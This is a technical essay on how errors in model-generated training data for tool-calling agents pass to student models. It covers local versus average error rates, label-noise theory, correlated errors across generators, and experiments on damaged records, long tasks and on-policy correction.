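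Most published error rates also describe data that has already been filtered. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* reports that, during development of its new dataset, typically 20% to 50% of the raw output at a given stage failed automatic checks or informal review. The error rate after filtering depends on both the generator and the filters, so a developer who uses the same generator with weaker filters shouldn't expect a rate as low.

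The measured error rate can depend heavily on how strict the checker is. *Switchcraft* compares the calls of GPT-5.3-chat with the reference calls in xLAM-60K, the public release of the APIGen data. A checker written for a different benchmark accepted 17% of the model's calls. A second checker, which ignores the order of items where order doesn't matter and lets the model omit an argument that has a documented default, accepted 82% of the same calls.

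Neither number measures the accuracy of GPT-5.3-chat or of the dataset, because the 18% that failed the more lenient checker are a mixture of mistakes by the model, mistakes in the reference calls and valid alternatives the checker didn't recognise.

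## Scattered errors and systematic errors

The second premise is that the generator's errors differ from one another and fall on unrelated requests. Scattered errors like these can be harmless even when they are fairly common. But the average error rate doesn't show whether errors are scattered or repeated, and a repeated error can ruin the model's calls to a tool even if it is rare in the training file as a whole.

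### The local error rate

Take all the records with one kind of request, *x*, such as a request to fly the drone a distance in feet. Let *q(y | x)* be the share of those records whose label is the call *y*, and let *y*\* be the correct call. The local error rate for *x* is the share with a wrong label:

$$e(x) = 1 - q(y^* \mid x)$$

The average error rate of the file weights each local rate by *P(x)*, the share of records of that kind:

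$$\bar e = \sum_x P(x)\, e(x)$$

As in the earlier example of the flashing red lights, a student that fits the data perfectly and decodes greedily will answer *x* with the most frequent label at *x*. Its answer is therefore correct if

$$1 - e(x) > \max_{y \neq y^*} q(y \mid x)$$

The average error rate doesn't appear in this condition. Suppose 500 of a file's 50,000 records, or 1%, are wrong. What the student learns depends on where those errors are.

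| Where the 500 errors fall | Local error rate there | Greedy student |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over all 50,000 records | 1% | Correct |
| A tool with 5,000 records, same mistake each time | 10% | Correct |
| A tool with 1,200 records, same mistake each time | 42% | Correct, narrowly |
| A tool with 600 records, same mistake each time | 83% | Wrong |
| A tool with 600 records, 500 different mistakes | 83% | Correct, in theory |

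If the 500 errors are spread evenly, a tool with 600 records has about 6 wrong labels, and the student learns the correct rule from the other 594. If all 500 fall on that tool and repeat one mistake, 83% of its labels are wrong and the student learns the wrong rule. If they are 500 different mistakes, each occurs only once, and the student still learns the correct rule from the 100 correct labels.

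The tool with 1,200 records is less safe than it looks. If half of its requests give distances in feet and all 500 errors fall on those, the local error rate for feet is again 83%. The student then gets every request in feet wrong while handling metres correctly.

The student can learn a wrong label only for kinds of request where at least half of the labels are wrong, so the share of the training file that those kinds make up is at most twice the average error rate. If the error rate is 1%, they make up at most 2% of the file. But this limit applies only to the training file, and the mix of requests in use may be quite different. Rezagholizadeh and Samiee's generator, for instance, covered every phone function about equally, however often people use it. If a fifth of real requests need the tool with the 500 repeated errors, a student trained on a file that is 99% correct will fail on that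 fifth.

Outvoting an error also requires correct records that the student treats as similar to it. If a request is unlike anything else in the file, no other record counteracts its label, and the student may memorise the label even if it is wrong.

A majority of correct examples also does not protect a student that samples its answers instead of decoding greedily, which means always taking the most probable token. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ErrOPD*, trained teacher models to make a specific mistake, such as ending a list one item early, in about 20% of their outputs. Students fine-tuned on those outputs made the same mistake in 18% to 23% of sampled answers. Qwen3 students trained with a related method made the mistake at about the teacher's rate when sampling, but nearly all of their greedy outputs were valid. Greedy outputs from Llama and Olmo 3 students got worse, so greedy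 decoding does not fully protect against a minority mistake either.

### When the best rule survives wrong labels

The theory behind outvoting is older than language models. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, considered a customs officer who learns to spot smugglers from past searches, some of which reached the wrong verdict. Suppose each verdict is wrong independently with probability η, which is less than one half. A rule that misjudges a share *d* of travellers will disagree with the recorded verdicts at a rate of

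$$d(1-\eta) + (1-d)\eta = \eta + d(1-2\eta)$$

The perfect rule has *d* = 0, so it disagrees the least. With enough examples, the officer can find a nearly perfect rule by choosing the one with the fewest disagreements. As η approaches one half, the rules' disagreement rates get closer together, so the officer needs more examples.

Angluin and Laird contrast random errors with malicious errors, where an adversary chooses which examples to spoil. They cite a result by Kearns and Li that, for a wide class of problems, no learner can guarantee an error rate as low as the rate of malicious errors. So 1% of malicious errors can leave a learner wrong at least 1% of the time, even though the same rate of random errors would do no harm given enough data. The errors in model-written training data are neither random nor chosen by an adversary.

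With more than two possible labels, theorists describe the errors with a noise transition matrix. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the probability that a request *x* whose correct answer is *i* receives the label *j*:

$$E_{ij}(x) = P(\text{label} = j \mid \text{correct answer} = i,\ \text{request} = x)$$

There are three standard cases:

- **Uniform noise:** every wrong label is equally likely, and the matrix is the same for all requests.
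- **Class-dependent noise:** some mix-ups are more likely than others, but only the correct answer matters. For example, 10% of the calls that should go to `set_drone_lighting` go to `configure_led_display`, however the user phrases the request.
- **Input-dependent noise:** the matrix changes with the request. The generator gets distances in metres right and distances in feet wrong.

For uniform and class-dependent noise, a single error rate can be enough to tell whether the best rule survives. Suppose a share ε of the labels for each correct answer is wrong, divided equally among *s* different mistakes. The correct label is the most frequent as long as 1 − ε is greater than ε/*s*, which means

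$$\varepsilon < \frac{s}{s+1}$$

Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues call this limit the tipping point in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022). It is 50% if the generator always makes the same mistake, 67% if it alternates between two mistakes and 90% if it alternates among nine. When the error rate depends on the input, some kinds of request can exceed the tipping point even if the average error rate is low. When Oyen and colleagues placed the wrong labels where they would do the most harm, a small neural network lost significant accuracy at average error rates of only 10% and 20%.

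These tipping points assume that every request has one definite answer. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, analysed two-label problems where the answer can be uncertain. Let the two labels be making a call and asking the user a question. Let *a* be the probability that the generator calls when it should have asked, and *b* the probability that it asks when it should have called. A student with perfect labels would call whenever a call was more than 50% likely to be right. With the generator's labels, the cutoff moves to

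$$\frac{\tfrac12 - a}{1 - a - b}$$

If the generator wrongly calls in 40% of the cases where it should ask, and never makes the opposite mistake, the cutoff falls to 17%. The student still handles clear requests correctly, but it guesses on many of the ambiguous ones. Natarajan and colleagues show that weighting the two labels differently in the loss can restore the original cutoff if neither error rate varies from request to request.

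Input-dependent noise has no such remedy in general. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise: Ignorance Is Bliss*, proved that if the most frequent label is wrong for some share of inputs, no method that learns from those labels alone is guaranteed to avoid the resulting errors. They also proved that training as if all the labels were correct is close to the best that any such method can guarantee. If the tool with 600 records has 500 wrong labels, the developer can't rely on a better training method to correct for them and needs information from outside the file, such as a corrected sample.

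### Random errors and realistic errors in practice

Neural networks can tolerate many random errors in their training data. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained a network to read handwritten digits. For every image with a reliable label, they added 100 with random labels, so only about 11% of the labels were correct, barely more than the 10% expected by chance. The network still read 91% of test digits correctly.

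They then made some wrong digits more common than others, with 20 noisy labels for each reliable one. Accuracy hardly changed until the most common wrong digit was almost as frequent as the correct one, much as the theory predicts. With more noise, the network needed more reliable labels to reach 90% accuracy, about 2,000 when there were ten noisy labels for each reliable one and about 10,000 when there were fifty. In all of these experiments, the errors depended at most on the correct digit, not on what the image looked like.

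Realistic errors do more harm than random ones. In *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (2022), Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to sort news by topic. When they replaced 70% of the labels on an English dataset with random wrong ones, accuracy fell by only about 10%. On a Hausa dataset, where about 50% of the labels were wrong, it fell by up to 35%. The Hausa labels came from keyword rules, such as one that used a list of African countries and their capitals to find texts about Africa. This kind of rule makes the same mistake whenever a keyword appears in a text about something else.

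The training losses may explain why the results differ. In the English data, examples with random wrong labels had much higher losses than the rest, so BERT wasn't fitting them. In the Hausa data, the losses of correctly and incorrectly labelled examples overlapped far more, probably because BERT could learn the pattern behind the mistakes. Methods for handling noisy labels improved results on the keyword-labelled data by less than 1.5 percentage points.

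Some of the extra damage in Hausa may come from a shortage of correct labels. The Hausa dataset had 2,045 training examples, of which about 1,000 were labeled correctly. The English dataset had 108,000, so about 32,000 correct labels remained even at 70% noise.

Real student models also do worse than the ideal one in the theory. Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues found that BERT first learned the general pattern and then, if training continued, memorised the wrong labels and became much less accurate. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports that randomly flipping 20% of the labels in a two-label task lowered the accuracy of three language models by 0.6 to 3.7 percentage points. Flipping 40% lowered it by 9 to 37 points, although 40% is below the tipping point.

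### Why one generator repeats its mistakes

A generator that misreads a schema behaves more like a keyword rule than a random flip. A typical pipeline uses one model with one set of instructions, so a misreading that occurs once is likely to recur on similar requests. In OpenAI's drone data, the three distances in feet that were labelled as metres are a systematic error, while the one blinking display that was labelled `pulse` looks more like a one-off mistake.

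Ambiguous tools and instructions make a generator more likely to repeat the same error. If two company tools have nearly the same description, as in Hathidara and colleagues' account of business software, a generator with a slight bias toward one may choose it almost every time. Loosely worded instructions can also make most labels of one type wrong, as they did at first in *AgentDrift*.

Low-temperature sampling strengthens the effect. Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's choices are. At temperature *T*, the model raises the probability of each option to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose there are two ways to read a schema:

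| Probability of the wrong reading at *T* = 1 | At *T* = 0.2 | As *T* approaches 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 12% | 0% |
| 55% | 73% | 100% |

Lowering the temperature removes errors where the generator was already more likely to choose the right reading, but makes them universal where it was more likely to choose the wrong one. The average error rate may well fall, but the remaining errors are systematic.

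Raising the generator's temperature doesn't help a student that decodes greedily. If the generator favours the wrong reading by 55% to 45%, the wrong label is still the most frequent one in the file. For a single choice like this, an ideal greedy student gives the same answer the generator would give under greedy decoding, so it avoids the generator's occasional slips but repeats its misreadings.

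Skimming the file won't reliably expose a repeated mistake. In the file with 500 errors, a random sample of 100 records contains one error on average, which would look like a slip, and 37% of samples contain none. Reading ten records for every tool would almost certainly expose a tool with 83% of its labels wrong. It might not expose a mistake that depends on something other than the tool, such as the unit of measurement, unless the reader thought to look for it.

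### Different models often make the same mistakes

Using several generators scatters the errors only if the generators make different mistakes, and much evidence suggests that language models often don't. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. So did more accurate models, even after allowing for those factors, so choosing the strongest generators available would probably scatter the errors less.

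The overlap can be even greater in a specialised field. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Multiple-choice questions probably exaggerate the problem, because question writers make the wrong options tempting. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on open-ended mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the 330 problems (5.2%), more than twice the share that the correlations between pairs of models would predict, but they may not all have given the same wrong answer. Tool calls fall somewhere between these two formats, since choosing a tool from a list is much like answering a multiple-choice question, while filling in a message or a search query is open-ended. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) reports that most of the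 models it tested consistently produced wrong argument values and wrong argument types. This shows that the models made the same kinds of error, but not that they made identical calls.

Correlation matters most when errors are rare. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that two models are both wrong. If their error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, it is

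$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose two generators are each wrong on 1% of requests. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on one request in 10,000. If their errors had a correlation of 0.25, both would be wrong on about 26 in 10,000. Gorbett and colleagues measured roughly that correlation when models judged whether statements were true. Correlated errors can also lead a judge model to accept the generator's mistakes.

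Pairing models from different families helped little. Gorbett and colleagues also used simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, cross-family pairs had a lower error correlation than same-family pairs (0.26 against 0.36), but both models in a pair still accepted 8.9% of false statements, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another type, cross-family pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9% against 8.4%. The accuracy of the individual models mattered about as much as the correlation, so a less accurate second generator can cancel the benefit of using a different family.

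### How far variety scatters errors

Some kinds of variety still help, though asking the same model again helps least. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied rough numerical estimates. On one dataset, the errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from two different models. Chen also found that combining answers from a varied group of models of similar quality worked better than combining repeated answers from one model.

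Collecting several answers to each request may still be worthwhile. Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, trained a small student model on a teacher model's answers to biomedical questions. The student's answers varied less than the teacher's when it was trained on one answer per question. When it was trained on five, the average similarity between its answers and the correct ones rose from 0.32 to 0.35, where 1 is a perfect match.

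This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that students closely reproduce a teacher's 20% error rate. The likely explanation is that the decision to end a list recurs in many records, so their students' training data contained both choices many times. But when the data contains only one answer to an unusual question, it doesn't show whether the teacher would usually have given a different one.

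Some evidence also supports varying the prompt. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that a model tended to get right or wrong together. Ali detected no such pattern when the model's answers were drawn independently, but one appeared when all the questions in a run shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. A developer who rotates the worked examples can therefore expect to break up errors that come from those examples. Errors that come from the model itself are harder to break up. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues in which changing the prompt or the sampling settings did not fix the sameness of a model's outputs.

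Using several generators, as Tan and colleagues did, is the most promising option for tool calls, because models differ in their behavior. In *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026), Gemini-2.0-Thinking had a refusal rate of 24.6% and a wrong-tool rate of 8.0%, while Grok-4 had a refusal rate of 3.7% and a wrong-tool rate of 24.1%.

Suppose four generators each write a quarter of the records for a tool. If one misreads the schema, the local error rate is 25% and the student learns the correct reading from the other three. If two share the misreading, the records are evenly split, and if three share it, the student learns the misreading. Mixing generators can be worse than using the best one alone if that one is right and the others share a mistake. In the test of Colombian law, at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, while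 the best single model was right on 90.5%. If most models misread a schema in the same way, rewriting the schema would help more than adding another generator.

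## What wrong examples do to the model trained on them

The third premise is that a few scattered errors barely affect the student. This is true of an ideal student, because correct labels outnumber errors that rarely repeat. Real students are small and see only a few examples of many kinds of request, so the premise has to be tested by experiment. Most of the published experiments use error rates far above 1%. In these, wrong tool calls did clear damage, while wrong reasoning did surprisingly little.

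### Damaging tool-call records on purpose

In the most direct test, Yuan and colleagues started with 40,001 single-turn records, mostly from the public xLAM-60K dataset, and applied seven kinds of damage at random.

| Damage | Times applied |
|---|---|
| Swap the request for another that uses the same function | 4,263 |
| Replace a value with a different value for the same argument | 4,140 |
| Delete an argument | 4,139 |
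| Replace the function with the most similar one available | 3,132 |
| Add an argument that belongs to another tool | 2,617 |
| Change the schema so that the call no longer fits it | 1,910 |
| Turn a number or a true/false value into text | 1,516 |

Of the records, 42% had at least one fault, and some had more than one. Yuan and colleagues then fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, on 16,000 records from the damaged pool and another on 16,000 undamaged records. They tested each model on 2,000 requests for functions it hadn't seen in training, and on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a public test of tool calling.

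| Training data | Own test | BFCL |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the damaged pool | 70.45 | 55.18 |
| Undamaged records | 81.65 | 60.23 |
| Damaged pool after repair by language models | 80.82 to 81.98 | 57.26 to 59.44 |

The planted errors lowered scores by up to 11 points on one test and 5 on the other. Their true effect may be smaller, because the two datasets differ in other ways too. Before sampling the undamaged records, Yuan and colleagues removed duplicates and any record that broke its schema, and either step may have helped the student. They also don't estimate how much these two scores would vary if they repeated the training. On the other hand, the undamaged records also contained errors, since they come from the APIGen data, where human annotators found many faults.

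The real student lost much more than the theory predicts for an ideal one, at least with errors this common. No single kind of damage affected more than 11% of the records, so most labels for any one decision, such as which function to call, were still right.

The third row of the table comes from seven large language models that tried to repair the data. Yuan and colleagues didn't tell them what was wrong or let them work through the records one by one. The models had to write code and leave any bulk reading to a much smaller model. They could also remove duplicates, change the mix of records and write new ones, so the improvement isn't due to corrected labels alone.

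On the first test, training on the repaired data gave about the same score as training on the undamaged data. That score somewhat overstates how well the repairs worked, because each model doing the repairs typically submitted about ten datasets, saw the score on the same 2,000 requests after each one, and was credited with its best. On BFCL, whose scores the models never saw, repair recovered between 41% and 84% of the lost points. Still, GPT-5.6-Sol's first datasets averaged 79.8, so it had undone most of the damage before getting any feedback. Other first attempts scored as low as 65.85, below the unrepaired sample.

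### Error rates closer to 1%

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* tests no error rate below 20%, and its models are small or old (GPT-2, Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B). Besides the two-label task discussed earlier, it includes translation and a task in which the model answers a question by copying a phrase from a passage. Copying a phrase is a lot like filling in a tool call's argument from a user's request. When 20% of the answers in the copying task were replaced with random ones from elsewhere in the data, Qwen2's score fell from 68.0 to 60.9 and Llama-2's from 85.7 to 79.0.

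Translation scores fell less. With 20% of the reference translations replaced by unrelated sentences, Llama-2's score fell from 52.0 to 51.9 and Qwen2's from 44.8 to 43.5. Typing errors in the inputs lowered the score by more than one point in only one of 27 comparisons, which supports treating a misspelt request as a much smaller problem than a wrong label.

Some of these results are erratic. Llama-2 scored 52.2 on the question-answering task when trained with 30% of the answers wrong, but 73.9 with 40% wrong. More errors can't have raised the score by 22 points, so chance differences between training runs must be large. The study's results therefore can't be extrapolated to a 1% error rate.

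A few experiments test error rates as low as 10%. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports a sharp drop in performance at that rate, relative to a model with no fine-tuning. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) tested wrong labels in prompt examples, without any training. With 10% of the labels replaced by plausible alternatives, accuracy fell by 1.8 points on two datasets, one of them about choosing tools. At 30%, plausible wrong labels lowered accuracy by 7.0 points and random ones by 3.9. A generator's mistakes are usually plausible, so experiments with random errors probably understate their harm.

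Few experiments, if any, train a tool-calling student with between 0.1% and 5% of its labels wrong, perhaps partly because the average effect is too small to detect. If the damage in Yuan and colleagues' experiment were proportional to the error rate, making 1% of the records bad would lower the score by about a quarter of a point. On a test of 2,000 requests, a score near 80% has a standard error of about 0.9 points from the choice of requests alone.

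Random variation in training can also change a model's score. Schröder (2026), in *The Frontier Must Grow*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the output of short programs, then retrained it on the same data with a different random seed. In one case, on a 2,340-question exam, the second model got 87 questions right that the first had missed and missed 57 that the first had got right, a net gain of 1.3 percentage points.

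So the third premise may well be true on average at 1%, and these experiments don't contradict it. But an average loss of a quarter of a point could come from a small loss on every tool or from one little-used tool that now fails every time.

### A student that copied its generator's mistakes

A case from outside tool calling shows how specific mistakes pass from training data to the student model. *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (Hosen, 2025) describes training Mistral-7B to advise people who want to study abroad, using 2,676 conversations written by Gemini 1.0 Pro. Every record passed the format checks, but no step checked whether the advice was correct.

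Hosen gave 50 new questions to the student and to the original Mistral model. A judge model that didn't know which answer was which preferred the original on 46% of the questions and the student on 18%. Hosen then checked some of the answers where the judge's accuracy scores differed against official sources, and found four confident errors by the student where the original model had been right. The student said that:

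- Harvard Medical School requires the GRE, a general admissions test for graduate study.
- International students in Australia can join the public health system after six months.
- Stanford offers a "Bachelor of Medicine", whose admission steps it then described.
- Brazilians can apply for certain named scholarships to study in Bangladesh, though nothing shows that these exist.

All four kinds of mistake were already in the training answers, though not word for word. One training answer gave the waiting period in Australia as 12 months instead of six. Others described a "Bachelor of Medicine" at Oxford and a nonexistent data science degree at Harvard Medical School. The student had learned to describe whatever degree the user names, and it did so for one university even though the original model had answered correctly about that university.

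Hosen also had a judge model check 40 random training answers against outside sources. It found clear errors in 11 (28%) and possible errors in another five, for a total of 40%. Because the sample is so small, the true rate could be from 16% to 55%. The rate is mainly of historical interest, because Gemini 1.0 Pro was already a fairly weak model when it wrote the data in 2024.

The inheritance is of more lasting interest, but the evidence for it is limited to four errors, and Hosen chose which answers to check partly because the judge had scored them differently. Hosen says the decisive test, which hasn't been run, is whether the student is still reliable on topics where the training answers are correct. The case does show that a student can lose correct knowledge it had before training, but it isn't strictly a counterexample to the third premise, since the errors in the training data were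 neither few nor scattered.

### Why wrong reasoning often does little harm

The best evidence for the third premise comes from models trained on worked solutions to problems in mathematics, science and programming. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) trained a student model only on solutions that ended in a wrong answer. The student still averaged 63.1% across several benchmarks, 3.2% lower than one trained only on correct solutions. Replacing every digit in the solutions with a random one, which produces statements such as "1+1=3", also had little effect. Deleting, inserting or shuffling whole steps hurt performance far more.

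*OpenThoughts* (2025), a project that builds training data for reasoning models, found no benefit from filtering out doubtful answers. It generated 63,200 answers and tested each filter by training on 31,600 of the answers that filter kept. On mathematics, a random sample of the same size beat every filter. Across all subjects, training on the full unfiltered set did about as well as the best filters, though that set was larger. The project decided not to filter answers.

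By contrast, filtering helped a great deal in the ToolBench experiment by Iskander and colleagues. The difference probably comes from what the student model has to learn from each kind of record. A worked solution trains it to break a problem into steps, check the result, and go back if something looks wrong. The student can already add, and at test time it works out a new answer to a new problem, so it doesn't need the particular numbers from the training solutions.

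The random digits also followed no pattern, so the student had no wrong rule to learn. The result fits the third premise well, but it is weak evidence about a generator that treats feet as metres every time.

A tool call also has no later step that could correct a mistake. If the student writes `pulse` where the user wanted `blink`, the display pulses. The argument values are the answer, so an error in them is closer to a wrong final answer than to a mistake in an intermediate step.

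Even so, the reasoning results may carry over to some tool calls. When the schema is in the prompt and the value is in the user's request, a competent student could make the call without fine-tuning, and the records mainly teach it the format. A few wrong phone numbers in the records shouldn't stop it from copying phone numbers correctly. Errors matter more when the records are the student's only source for something, such as a company's rule about which of two similar tools to use, or the schemas themselves if the developer leaves them out of the prompt.

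### Errors in long tasks

An error by the student can do more harm in a long task than in a single call, because it also affects the steps that follow. If the student opens the wrong file at step 3, it has to choose step 4 in a situation the generator may never have been in, so the training data may contain no example of what to do next.

Theorists have a bound on how much damage this can do. Training a model to reproduce recorded behaviour is known as behaviour cloning, and supervised fine-tuning on trajectories is an instance of it. Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that the cost of imperfect imitation can grow with the square of the task's length. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs*, state the bound for AI agents as

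$$c(\text{student}) \le c(\text{generator}) + \frac{H(H-1)}{2}\,\varepsilon$$

Here *H* is the number of steps in the task, *c* is the expected number of wrong steps, and ε is the chance at each step that the student acts differently from the generator, measured in situations the generator reached.

The square comes from adding up the worst case. The chance that the student first departs from the generator at step *t* is at most ε, and in the worst case it never recovers, so all of the remaining *H* − *t* steps are wrong. Adding ε(*H* − *t*) over every step gives the second term. If the student departs once in a thousand steps, this term adds at most 0.01 wrong steps to a task of 5 steps and at most 1.6 to a task of 57.

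Real agents usually do better than this because they often recover. If 40.4% of the steps after a wrong step are also wrong, as in the programming runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, each mistake leads to an average of about 1.7 wrong steps in a row, counting the first. The expected number of extra wrong steps then grows roughly in proportion to the task's length and is about 0.1 at 57 steps.

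Foster, Block and Misra showed in 2024 that the growth can disappear under certain conditions. Suppose that a task scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, whatever its length. Going wrong at step 2 then lowers the score no more than going wrong at step 50, so only the chance that the student departs from the generator anywhere in the task matters. The usual fine-tuning loss is summed over the whole trajectory, so minimising it directly keeps that chance down. The number of trajectories the student needs then doesn't have to grow with their length, provided that the student is capable of matching the generator's behaviour and that longer tasks don't require it to learn more, for example because the same skills serve at every step. A small student may well be incapable of matching a frontier model.

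These results all measure how far the student falls short of the generator. The generator's own errors are a separate term, *c*(generator), that no amount of training data reduces. If the generator is wrong on 0.5% of steps, it averages about 0.29 errors in a 57-step task, and so does a student that imitates it perfectly. An imperfect student may make those errors as well as its own, though a student that decodes greedily tends not to repeat one-off slips.

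### Which steps the student should copy

A developer who keeps only successful trajectories still trains the student on every wrong step in them. *GeoDisaster* (2026), which builds agents for analysing disasters from geographic data, warns that imitating such trajectories teaches the student to tolerate broken rules, since a later step in the recorded trajectory made up for them. Later steps may not do so when the student is in use. The paper's method replaces each wrong action it finds with a corrected one.

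There is some evidence that, in training examples, how an agent works matters more than whether it succeeded. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) trained an agent on trajectories chosen either for good behaviour or for good outcomes. The agent scored 30.66 with the first set and 26.13 with the second, though the first set led to improvements in 7 of the 12 test settings and the second in 8. For similar reasons, *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) rejects trajectories in which a wrong assumption persists through most of the work, but keeps those in which the agent makes a mistake and corrects it. Discarding all the failures would also be a mistake. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that work through a command line, points out that keeping only successful records can remove the steps that teach recovery.

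Schröder tested whether a student model should learn from all of its teacher's actions. A 27-billion-parameter model tried to fix software bugs, and an 8-billion-parameter student trained on the attempts that passed verification. One version of the student learned to reproduce every action, including searches and file reads, while a second, otherwise trained the same way, learned only the actions that edit or write files.

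| Test | Original model | Trained on every action | Trained on edits only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 development tasks, first training seed | 21 | 13 | 30 |
| 46 development tasks, second training seed | 21 | 18 | 23 |
| 46 reserved tasks, average of three attempts | 20.0 | 16.3 | 23.0 |

With the first seed, training on every action made the student worse than it had been before training. It edited a file in 22 of its 46 attempts, compared with 39 for the student trained only on edits. The difference between the two students was too small to be conclusive with the second seed but clear on the reserved tasks (p = 0.01). The edits-only student's advantage over the original model on those tasks could be due to chance.

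Errors don't explain all of this. Many of the extra actions were probably sensible, and the student may have learned to search and read for too long. But the experiment shows that a trajectory can be verified as successful and still contain steps that aren't worth copying. This fits the earlier finding in *RS-Claw-Evolution* that students did better when the failed calls in their training data were masked.

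### Teaching a student to recover

If student models do worse on long tasks because they can't recover from mistakes, an obvious remedy is to train them on mistakes followed by corrections. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, using small models on multiplication and Sudoku. They inserted one to four wrong steps into a fifth of the training solutions, and followed each with a sentence acknowledging the mistake and then the correct step. They masked the wrong steps, so the students were trained only to notice and correct them.

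The students became good at noticing inserted errors but remained poor at noticing natural ones. On Sudoku, a Qwen2.5 student flagged 94% of the inserted errors but only 8% of the errors that a model trained on clean solutions had made. On multiplication, a Gemma student flagged 83% and 20% respectively. Qwen2.5 did better on multiplication, where it noticed 78% of the natural errors, but it corrected only 40% of them. When it failed to correct one, it often repeated the original mistake.

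The inserted errors were realistic on multiplication, the task Wu and colleagues checked, where their program could reproduce at least 95% of the models' real mistakes exactly. But the program couldn't reproduce the context of those mistakes, since a model makes a given mistake where it judges it correct. The final scores reflect this. Training on inserted errors added less than 5 points on multiplication. On Sudoku, it added about 10 points for two of the models and nothing for the third.

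This seems to conflict with *RS-Claw-Evolution*, where failed calls and recoveries in the training data helped. But a tool that rejects a call usually returns an error message, so the student doesn't have to detect the mistake on its own. Recoveries in the generator's trajectories are therefore likely to help with malformed calls and missing files. They are less likely to help with a valid call that does the wrong thing, because it produces no error message.

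### Correcting the student's own attempts

Another remedy is on-policy training, in which the student attempts the task and the stronger model corrects those attempts instead of writing whole trajectories. The corrections then address mistakes the student actually makes, in situations it gets into.

Lyu and colleagues first trained a 7-billion-parameter student on a small set of complete trajectories from a 72-billion-parameter teacher. The student then attempted new tasks. When it got an answer wrong, the teacher replaced only the earliest mistaken step, and the student continued from there. If the student then reached the right answer, the corrected attempt became training data. Most tasks needed at most one correction.

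Across eight tests of mathematics and factual research, students trained in this way averaged 46.1, compared with 43.0 for students that had copied complete trajectories for the same number of tasks. Further training with reinforcement learning, in which the student practises and is rewarded for success, raised the average from 46.1 to 52.3, slightly above the teacher's 51.1.

Lyu and colleagues also derive a better bound for this method, in which the extra cost is at most *H*ε, so it grows only in proportion to the task's length. This bound requires the student to agree with the teacher in situations the student reaches, which is harder to achieve than agreement on the teacher's trajectories. The table compares the two bounds for a teacher that is wrong on 0.5% of steps and a student that departs from it on 0.1%.

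| Steps in the task | Teacher's own errors | Extra errors at most, copying trajectories | Extra errors at most, correcting attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 57 | 0.29 | 1.60 | 0.06 |

In short tasks, the teacher's errors are the larger problem with either training method. In long tasks, they are the larger problem only when the teacher corrects the student's attempts. A developer who adopts that better method therefore has more reason to care about the teacher's accuracy.

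*Persistent Teacher Anchoring for Tool-Using Agents* makes the corrections earlier, before any tool runs. The student proposes a short stretch of text, and the teacher replaces the first word or word fragment to which it assigns too low a probability. The program runs the call only after the teacher has checked the whole turn. After the same amount of later reinforcement learning, students trained this way scored 2.5 points higher on search tasks and 2.8 points higher on image tasks than students whose teacher had only scored their attempts afterwards. A question counted as solved if any of four tries was right.

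On the image tasks, corrections inside tool calls made up only 0.82% of the text the student learned from. In one variant, the experimenters switched off just those corrections, and average accuracy on three tests fell by 8.5 to 11 points, to below that of the simpler method.

This result doesn't mean an error rate of 0.82% lowers scores by 10 points. One wrong number can spoil a whole call, and calls are probably a small part of the text, so the share of spoiled calls must have been higher than 0.82%. The students also still trained on the teacher's preferences where the errors occurred. Much of the drop probably came from running bad calls and then learning from everything that followed. Each setting also had only one training run. Still, the result is a reason not to judge errors by how little of the file they take up.

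Developers already use related methods on large models. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes using a preliminary version of the model to find decisions that tend to go wrong, then collecting corrected actions for similar cases. The final model trains on these corrections alongside complete trajectories.

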